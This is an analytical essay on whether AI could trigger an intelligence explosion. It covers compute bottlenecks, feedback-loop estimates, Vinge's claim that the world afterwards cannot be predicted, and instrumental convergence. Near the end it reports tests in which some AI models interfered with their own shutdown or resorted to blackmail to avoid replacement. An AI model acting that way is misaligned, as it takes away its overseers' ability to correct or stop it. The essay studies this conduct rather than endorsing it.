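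Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. If companies shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the data as suggesting that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

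Other evidence makes the small experiments look less useful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little.

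Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case of this pattern with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, after which capability stays at T² until someone builds more computers. They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept increasing the scale. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

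### Tasks that stay human, and the length of a cycle

AI may also speed up only part of the work, leaving the rest as a bottleneck. If two processes each use half of a model's computing power and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this partial automation to cause "growth spurts" that stall once most of the remaining work is in the part AI has not sped up.

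Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests which parts of the work might be automated first. AI agents can cheaply try out different prompts and supporting software, but testing whether a pretraining change works at scale takes a long, expensive run. Pretraining may therefore depend on human judgement for longer.

An intelligence explosion can continue while some tasks still need humans, if AI keeps taking over those tasks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years. In the model, higher output also pays for further research, a boost that is missing when the stock of computers is fixed. Chan and colleagues accept the result in principle but note that nobody has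 data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

The equations also assume that each improvement feeds back immediately. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. He finds such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

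This is a serious problem for the r = 1.2 row of the table. The eleventh doubling in that row takes three months, about as long as a leading company now needs to train a new model. Later doublings would have to come faster than companies could train models from scratch. Companies might improve existing models instead, or find ways to train new ones faster, but it is unclear how much either could help.

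### Forethought's three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers three ways AI can improve AI, through better software, better chips and more chips. The table gives the odds the paper's three authors put on accelerating progress if neither regulation nor conflict interferes. It also shows how far each feedback loop could multiply effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, before reaching physical limits.

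| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | 65% | 75% | 10^6 |
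| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 10^5, or 10^14 using all the sun's energy |

The odds rise down the table because physical production can make more of its own inputs. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots, unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in robot design then pushes r above 1. But an explosion that needed new factories would take much longer to start. More's objection that fast minds must wait for the physical world applies most strongly to this kind of explosion and least to one in software.

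A thousandfold rise in effective computing power has recently produced about one jump in capability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If software really can improve by a factor of 10^13, software alone would allow about four such jumps, and chip technology would allow two more. That limit is about 43 doublings away, too far to stop an explosion early. But it is a rough estimate, and nobody has come near the limit. The odds in the table are judgements by people who have worked on these models for years.

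### How strong the loop is now

None of the estimates of r shows how much AI currently adds to research, because they describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

- r, the returns to research
- the proportional gain in research effort from each gain in AI capability
- the gain in capability from each proportional gain in software efficiency

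If the product is greater than 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even without more people or computers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability, and a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to it. When r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15 percent per point.

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise in research effort over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Efficiency doubles every 4.5 points, so each doubling would raise research effort by only about half, while the threshold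 requires research effort to double as well. Meeting the threshold would have required research effort to rise nearly twelvefold over the 16 points.

The fourfold figure is very probably too high. It comes from staff judging their own work, and engineering is only part of research, so speeding it up speeds up research by less. A twofold gain would mean just over 4 percent per point. But the result depends just as much on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, the loop would already be at the threshold at 9 percent, and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate is 1.9. The average also covers more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

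Most of the evidence that AI is contributing more comes from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues collect the main figures:

| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that AI completes under only high-level supervision | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
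| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times higher in mid-2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often AI made better research decisions than human researchers | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its internal coding AI | Up a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gain that technical workers report from AI | 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026 | METR survey |
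| Effect of AI on experienced programmers | They worked more slowly with it in early 2025 | METR study |

The rise from 1 to 26 percent measures AI's share of the work, which can grow much faster than the pace of research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The number of lines of code is a still weaker guide, since AI can write more code than a task needs. OpenAI's hundredfold increase measures spending rather than results.

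Test results for the models themselves are mixed. In developers' own evaluations, AI generally outperforms people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it often fails at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. An automated system has generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme.

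When efficiency and computing power grow at a steady rate, the ECI rises in a straight line. If the loop were already strong enough to accelerate progress noticeably, that line should be bending upward. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra imply a rise of about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the average of about 14 that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024. This rate is consistent with a loop below the threshold, but it can't show how far below, because models now in use reflect research from months earlier.

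A feedback loop could also speed up some abilities and leave others behind. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Software efficiency could then satisfy the condition on r and keep accelerating without much effect on the wider economy.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is preliminary but consistent with an explosion, and that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for the threshold and on Ho and Whitfill for r. Whitfill is also one of Cunningham's co-authors, and Davidson is one of Chan's, so the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups with separate data. Some of the authors are senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who can see evidence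 that outsiders can't but also have an interest in how powerful their products appear.

Forecasters disagree widely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of past predictions, gave 8 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, so it could come true even if each successor took longer to build than the last.

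## The claim that the future beyond it cannot be predicted

The unpredictability claim is about what happens after the singularity. If it is true, even a forecaster who correctly dated the first AI able to build its own successor would be unable to predict what followed. Vernor Vinge made the claim famous, but over twenty years he stated it in stronger and weaker versions, and the arguments for it support the weaker ones much better.

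### Four degrees of ignorance

"Unpredictable" can mean at least four things:

- **Lower accuracy.** Forecasters can still say what is likely, but they are wrong more often and have to give wider ranges.
- **No detail.** Forecasters can foresee some general outcomes, but not the particular events and inventions that bring them about.
- **No forecast.** Nothing anyone says beforehand about the later world is better than a guess.
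- **No understanding.** People could not make sense of the later world even if someone who lived in it explained it to them.

People can have the ability to understand something or to predict it, one without the other. Geologists understand earthquakes fairly well but can't predict when the next one will strike. A passenger who doesn't know how a jet engine works can predict quite accurately when the plane will land. So showing that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible does not show that their effects would be unpredictable.

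Vinge's 1993 paper called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", which, taken literally, rules out any forecast of what follows. When Vinge asked himself what would happen a month or two after it, he said he had only analogies to offer. He wrote that science-fiction writers already faced an "opaque wall". They had once been able to set their grandest technical fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. Even empires within the solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans.

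The writers' experience is weaker evidence than that. A novelist needs a lot of detail and characters whom readers can follow. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that such futures are hard to write about because neither he nor his audience is post-human. His ways around the problem all keep the story at a human scale. In his space novels, for example, "Zones" limit progress in parts of the galaxy. A forecast can be useful without characters, so the novelists' difficulty is good evidence only that we lose the ability to predict the details.

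In 1998, Vinge replied to commentators Hanson had invited. Earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but these critics objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge fell back on his milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". He called this "still very credible", though his intuition continued to favour the strong claim.

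The mild form of the claim is only that progress will be less understandable than before. Such progress may still be largely understandable, so the wording commits Vinge only to predictions being less accurate or less detailed. His use of "qualitatively" suggests something more, but he did not say what. Hanson thought that very little of the claim was left. In one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

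Vinge sometimes went beyond the mild form. In the 2003 interview he called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", although a few answers later he said only that it was "probably unknown". *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a later talk, again describes it as "unknowable".

### What the black hole comparison gets wrong

In his 1983 column, Vinge wrote that the transition would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Other writers compare it to a black hole's event horizon instead, as Yudkowsky did when he named his event horizon school. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explains that light and everything else disappear from our universe at the event horizon, while the singularity is the anomaly at the centre. It quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who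 wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

Only a black hole's horizon hides anything from outside observers, because no signal from inside it can get out. At the singularity, the equations of general relativity give infinite values and stop describing anything physical. Of Vinge's two best-known phrases, the "opaque wall" is therefore like a horizon, and the point where "our models must be discarded" is like a singularity. He conflated the horizon and the singularity in the 1983 column, since the centre of a black hole is inaccessible to outsiders only because a horizon surrounds it.

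In 1998 Vinge described a singularity as a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. On that definition the claim is again fairly mild, because somebody might find the more complicated model in advance.

The horizon is the more popular half of the comparison, and it fails in several ways. First, events can be hidden and still be predictable. A physicist outside a black hole cannot watch someone fall from the horizon to the centre, but can reliably calculate what will happen to them. If the black hole at the centre of our galaxy did not rotate, the longest possible fall would take about a minute. Forecasters never receive signals from the future either, so they always have to work from present causes.

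A black hole's horizon is also the same for every outside observer, whereas a prediction horizon depends on who is forecasting and what the question is. Assuming nobody alters the Moon's orbit, an astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse in 2090, but an economist can't predict wages that far ahead.

Finally, people can stay outside a black hole, but everyone moves into the future and learns more on the way. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that people would therefore never reach the singularity. As they became more intelligent, they would see further ahead and still regard themselves as ordinary humans, so it would always recede.

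Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would experience something more like a horizon. In a post that Finney and colleagues include, he gave two reasons for keeping the word "singularity" anyway. First, the flexible human mind had coped with earlier technological horizons, but this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child, and said it hardly seemed adequate to call the child an enhanced embryo.

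The embryo illustrates a break in identity well, but not a limit on prediction, since a doctor can foresee the childhood that an embryo can't. Lorrey's point is also limited, because it applies only to those who become more intelligent. He expected other people to fall behind and find the leaders incomprehensible.

Vinge himself did not hold to the comparison when Marshall, in *time will tell*, asked him how anyone could know about a singularity if it lay beyond a rim like a black hole's. He answered that a singularity would be "strikingly evident", very likely with spectacular physical effects and breakthroughs that no ordinary human understood. People would therefore see a great deal that they did not understand, whereas physicists understand a good deal about what happens inside a black hole's horizon but can see none of it.

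### Three arguments for the claim

Vinge relied mostly on analogies, but arguments for unpredictability can be set out as premises. The one closest to his own thinking is about cleverer minds:

1. After the singularity, minds much more intelligent than people will decide what happens.
2. To predict what a mind will do, a forecaster must be able to reproduce its reasoning.
3. Nobody can reproduce the reasoning of a mind much more intelligent than their own.
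4. Therefore nobody can predict what will happen after the singularity.

Vinge encountered a version of this claim early in his career, when he tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human to the editor John W. Campbell. Campbell replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a 2001 interview, Vinge put the argument more cautiously, saying that the world after the singularity would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would not come from us.

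The argument's great merit is that it identifies a specific point in time. Inventors have always changed the world in unexpected ways, but until now all of them have been human. The third premise is also hard to deny, at least for anyone who has to reason in a reasonable amount of time.

The second premise is the weak one. Campbell was right that an author writing from inside a superhuman mind needs to know its thoughts, but a forecaster often doesn't. A beginner at chess can't predict which moves a grandmaster will play, but can predict who will win. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that forecasts would lose detail about anything superhuman minds decide, but not that forecasting would be impossible.

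Another argument is about speed:

1. People need a certain amount of time to study a change and work out where it leads.
2. After the singularity, the world will change greatly in less time than that.
3. Therefore people's forecasts will be out of date before they finish making them.

Stiegler, a science-fiction writer, described the singularity in a 1989 story as a time when the effort to keep up with change "will overwhelm us". That is a problem for people living through it. Someone writing decades earlier has plenty of time to think, and the question for them is how much change lies in between.

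Suppose a forecaster can see ahead through three doublings of technology, however long they take. If each doubling takes ten years, the forecaster can always see 30 years ahead, so every date eventually comes into view. On a hyperbolic curve with e = 1, however, three doublings take seven-eighths of the time left before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. With 40 years left, the forecaster sees 35 years ahead, and with eight years left, only seven. A forecaster who could see through ten doublings, or any other finite number, would also stop short of that date.

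But the wall disappears if growth stops after some number of doublings, as it must in any real process. Once only three doublings are left, the forecaster can see past the end of the growth. Rapid change also does not always make outcomes harder to predict. When a glass hits the floor, we know roughly where the pieces will be a second later, even though we cannot follow the cracks as they spread.

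The philosopher Karl Popper published the third argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were thinkers, Marxists among them, who believed they had found laws of history:

1. The course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge.
2. Nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, because anyone who knew it would already have discovered it.
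3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the second premise with the wheel. If someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel, a listener will ask what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe one, which more or less amounts to inventing it.

Popper's argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. We can predict that researchers will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Popper also allowed for other social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain conditions will lead to a certain result. And his argument applies only to people predicting their own discoveries, so a teacher who already knows the answer can predict what a pupil will find out.

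A more serious problem for the unpredictability claim is that Popper's argument applies to every period. A scribe in 1440 could not have described the discoveries of the next century, and neither could a chemist in 1800 or a physicist in 1930. The argument's premises do not depend on a date or a superhuman mind. If it showed that the world after the singularity is unknowable, it would show the same of the world after 1850, so it gives no reason to single out the singularity. Popper also held that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, so superhuman machines that kept making discoveries would face an unknown future too.

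A defender could add the premise that knowledge will grow much faster after a certain date, so that unforeseeable discoveries will accumulate sooner. This is reasonable, but then the date comes from the acceleration premise. Popper's argument only explains why acceleration would reduce how far ahead we can predict.

### Mark Twain, goldfish and insects

The strongest claim is that people could not understand the later world even if someone explained it. The main support for this is a comparison with animals. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a 1997 version, in which Vinge imagines using a time machine to bring Mark Twain to the present. Vinge thought you could explain to Twain how everything works within a day or two, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish, however, would stay "permanently clueless" no matter how hard you tried. Vinge thought people facing earlier progress were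 like Twain, but that they would be like the goldfish when facing progress after the singularity.

Twain's case also shows that understanding a period is different from predicting it. He died in 1910, and although he might have learned about 1997 in two days, he could hardly have predicted much of it. People might likewise be able to understand what is coming once it arrives, but be unable to foresee it.

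Hanson disputed the idea that every mind is incomprehensible to less intelligent ones. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans are capable of it. The best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Hanson pointed out that even quite stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. He saw little reason to doubt that people could learn or develop the concepts needed to describe superhuman minds. He also noted that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

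His reply answers the goldfish comparison, but explaining something in "enough detail" can take impractically long. A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow any program step by step. At one step a second, it would take about 32 million years to follow what a machine that performs 10^15 steps a second does in a single second. Even someone who checked every step might not understand what the program as a whole was doing. A superhuman mind that wanted to explain itself would have to summarise, and we would learn only what the summary included. That would give us a partial understanding, far better than a goldfish's but possibly much worse than Twain's.

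Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five to ten years. He described a superhuman whose self-aware part was no greater than a person's. It would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, because its decisions would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. We might understand what such a being decided but not how it reached the decision.

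Damien Sullivan replied on the list that companies are already like this. A human chief executive makes decisions using more processing than any one person could do, and Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity has already happened. If so, people have still been able to predict a great deal about companies and aeroplanes, so the fact that no individual understands the whole is weak evidence that prediction has ended.

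Hal Finney accepted the comparison with animals but drew the opposite conclusion. He chose insects, which probably have no understanding of anything. He argued that the fair question is whether their instinctive model of the world works as well for people as for everything else they deal with, and he thought it did. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects some of them from collectors. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people while predicting only the few things about us that matter to them. So even if superhuman minds are as far above us as we are above ants, we may be able to predict some of their behaviour in terms simple enough for us to use.

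A single successful prediction refutes the claim that no forecast is possible, and Finney supplies several, but they are less reassuring than he suggests. A butterfly has no instinct to avoid ploughs or insecticides, which may well decide whether it survives. Natural selection also had a very long time to fit insects to life among large animals, by killing those whose instincts were wrong. People would have no such history with superhuman minds. Unlike insects, they can reason about dangers they have never met, but Finney's argument does not show how much that reasoning would help.

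### A wall or a fog

Hanson thought the view ahead "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp limit to what can be predicted. He accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict. But he asked Vinge to disavow the image of an opaque wall hiding the future, saying that Vinge clearly didn't believe in it, since he enjoyed working out what lay beyond. Hanson also thought the word "unknowable" did harm, because it had become a mental block for many capable people and some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity. Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about that world, nobody would have a reason to try to steer towards a good one.

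Vinge answered that, despite his intuition, he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. He did not disavow the wall or rebuke his admirers, but he conceded a good deal to Hanson and Bostrom, because speculation can save lives only if some of it is more accurate than guessing.

Even a completely opaque wall can look like a fog if nobody knows its date. If every date in Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 had been equally likely, a forecast for 2010 would have had a 20 percent chance of falling beyond the wall, one for 2020 a 60 percent chance, and one for 2030 a 100 percent chance. A forecaster in 1993 would therefore have found later years in that range progressively harder to predict. So Hanson's fog is not evidence against a wall, and science-fiction writers who could no longer foresee the future couldn't tell from that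 alone that they had reached one.

The difference between a wall and a fog matters only for predictions about what would follow the arrival of superhuman minds. A wall would make all such predictions worthless, whereas in a fog some would still be better than others. Finney's insects and Hanson's point about abstract thought favour the fog. The argument from cleverer minds gives a reason to expect prediction to become abruptly harder at that point, at least for whatever those minds control. That would limit prediction more than Hanson allowed, but much less than an opaque wall would.

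## What can be predicted about minds more capable than one's own

Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a more capable agent's particular actions while still being able to predict their results. A chess beginner watching a grandmaster is in this position. The idea includes Vernor Vinge's point that nobody can follow a smarter mind step by step, but not his "opaque wall" across the future. How much a forecaster can predict depends mostly on knowing what the agent wants.

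### Moves and results

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a machine that played better than they did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to prediction "without machine aid", since the programmers could run a copy of the program to see its moves.

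Yudkowsky reports that the event horizon school also uses the example of Deep Blue to support its strong claim, but the example doesn't show that the future is absolutely unpredictable. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

The Elo rating system turns this confidence into a number:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

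Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and E is that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. An 800-point lead gives 0.99. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could make this forecast, because the formula doesn't include any moves and the ratings come entirely from the results of past games.

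*Vingean uncertainty* also describes an opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. You would predict the two players equally well on any single turn, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue made a move that looked bad, you would probably have missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue would probably just be bad.

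In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without predicting the steps. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that the same is true of coin tosses, since each toss is unpredictable but a long series comes out close to half heads. A comment on the original essay gives a good answer. If you know the odds of every bounce in a pinball machine, you can work out where the ball will end up, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result of his chess game. You also need to know that he is trying to win.

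Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If his friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, greater skill would make him more certain to miss it.

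An agent's competence alone is very little help in predicting what it will do. A 400-point rating lead is useless for forecasting a game if the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose. Seeing what an unknown agent has built helps a little. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently and that somebody intelligent designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

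Chess is also an unusually easy case for forecasting because the rules limit what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice facing a powerful chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside a game, even a correct prediction of the result may leave out what matters most. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving every living person tumours to test treatments. A forecaster might correctly predict that it would find a cure without foreseeing how it would do so.

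### Subgoals that most goals share

Some of an agent's intermediate goals may be predictable even when nobody knows its final goals, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to driving: drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them sometimes need to stop for fuel. Similarly, an agent will find almost any goal easier to reach if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, and has plenty of resources and information. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, which is known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

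Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that money or power is useful for most goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predictions of catastrophe need the stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

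The distinction is sound, but the bank example depends on scruples we know Thorstad has. We can't assume an agent has them if we know nothing about its values. Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, given such ignorance, an agent is as likely to dislike power for its own sake as to like it.

Several researchers have tried to prove the thesis by counting goals. Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down or stay on and settle in any one of three states. If it ranks these four outcomes in a random order, shutdown comes first a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of possible goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021. They defined power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. They showed that positions with more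 options give more power under most ways of rearranging the rewards.

Thorstad's best reply is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are 100 of them against the three in the room, the same counting implies that 97 percent of goals favour Dreamland. Either we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, the count depends on how finely someone divided the outcomes, and it was never good evidence that agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, whatever other agents with rearranged values would do. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals.

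This seriously weakens the counting argument, but it does less damage to the simpler idea that an agent that has been switched off can't do much about its goals. Tarsney's more careful version is that if an agent can stay alive, do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, survival never reduces its options. Free information never reduces them either, because the agent can ignore it. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in 1966. In practice, survival and information usually require giving something up, and in those cases these results don't determine what an agent will do.

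Tarsney also shows that no ranking by power can predict the choices of an unknown agent in every case. Take ten possible outcomes and two options:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- The agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes and dreads the other should rule that one out, which guarantees a good result. Raising the probability of one of the nine would give only an 11/12 chance of a good result. If the agent instead wants one particular outcome and doesn't care about the rest, it should raise that outcome's probability to 3/12, because ruling out another would leave it at 1/9. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, and the forecaster was trying to make a prediction without knowing that.

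The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can more easily reach nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of dominating the world than that of an agent with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

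The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also starts from randomly chosen desires, found only three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to preserve one's desires, and to keep more choices open for later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the tendency to preserve desires, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This argument shows at most that changing a goal isn't irrational. An agent that planned ahead using its present goal could still foresee the change and try to prevent it.

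Some of the predicted behaviour has appeared in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models interfered with the shutdown and carried on, occasionally even when told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

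That finding counts against a fixed drive to survive, but staying on to finish a task is close to what Omohundro described. In Anthropic's tests that year, set in invented companies, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when these were the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The testers had deliberately left few harmless options, and the models may have been imitating the many stories in their training text about machines fighting for survival.

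Thorstad got a more reassuring result when he asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours. But a chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how an agent would act. Together, the tests support the prediction that resistance to shutdown can arise without anyone asking for it. The general thesis doesn't predict how often it arises, which seems to depend heavily on the instructions.

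### Values fixed at the start

In 1998 Bostrom suggested that forecasters might be able to work out a superintelligence's goals in advance. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so people should be able to influence their values. A superintelligence would have no reason to change its most fundamental values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because history would settle onto one of a few tracks and follow it to the end. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

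Bostrom acknowledged that even if we knew a superintelligence's goal was to maximize pleasure, it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would do so, and harder to imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like.

The weaker point is his assumption that the makers will get the values they intend. He allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine to fill the universe with park benches. Such a machine could arise without anyone intending it. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in sight, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

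Thorstad thinks mistakes like these come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions too well to repeat them on a catastrophic scale. He may be right, but the track hypothesis requires a forecaster to know which values a machine will act on, and a machine can understand human values perfectly without acting on them. The hypothesis also works best if one set of values determines the outcome, because several superintelligences with different values might settle on a compromise that none of the tracks leads to.

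### Competition and selection

In a July 1998 message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson made a prediction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He assumed only that some parts of a future civilisation expand, and that they differ in their strategies. The parts that expand faster then make up a growing share of the civilisation, whether or not most of its members wanted to expand.

A small difference in growth rates can determine which group dominates a population if it lasts. Suppose 1 percent of a population grows by 2 percent a year and the rest by 1 percent. After a thousand years, the faster-growing group makes up about 99.5 percent of the total. A forecaster could predict this from the growth rates without knowing anything about what either group thinks.

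Dan Clemmensen objected that there might be no population to select from. A single superintelligence might have no interest in expanding, and several might all decide to merge. He added that a superintelligence could control its own motivations. Hanson answered that cultures have controlled their members' motivations for millennia, mostly by teaching the young, and selection has still had a big effect on which cultures we see. He also suggested that even a single vast mind might need separate parts to cope with complexity.

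The reply about cultures is strong, but no culture has been able to copy itself exactly or inspect every member. A superintelligence that could do both might stop its parts from varying, and selection cannot occur without variation. Selection also takes time, so we might be able to use it to predict a good deal about a civilisation that had been spreading for ten thousand years, but almost nothing about its first decade.

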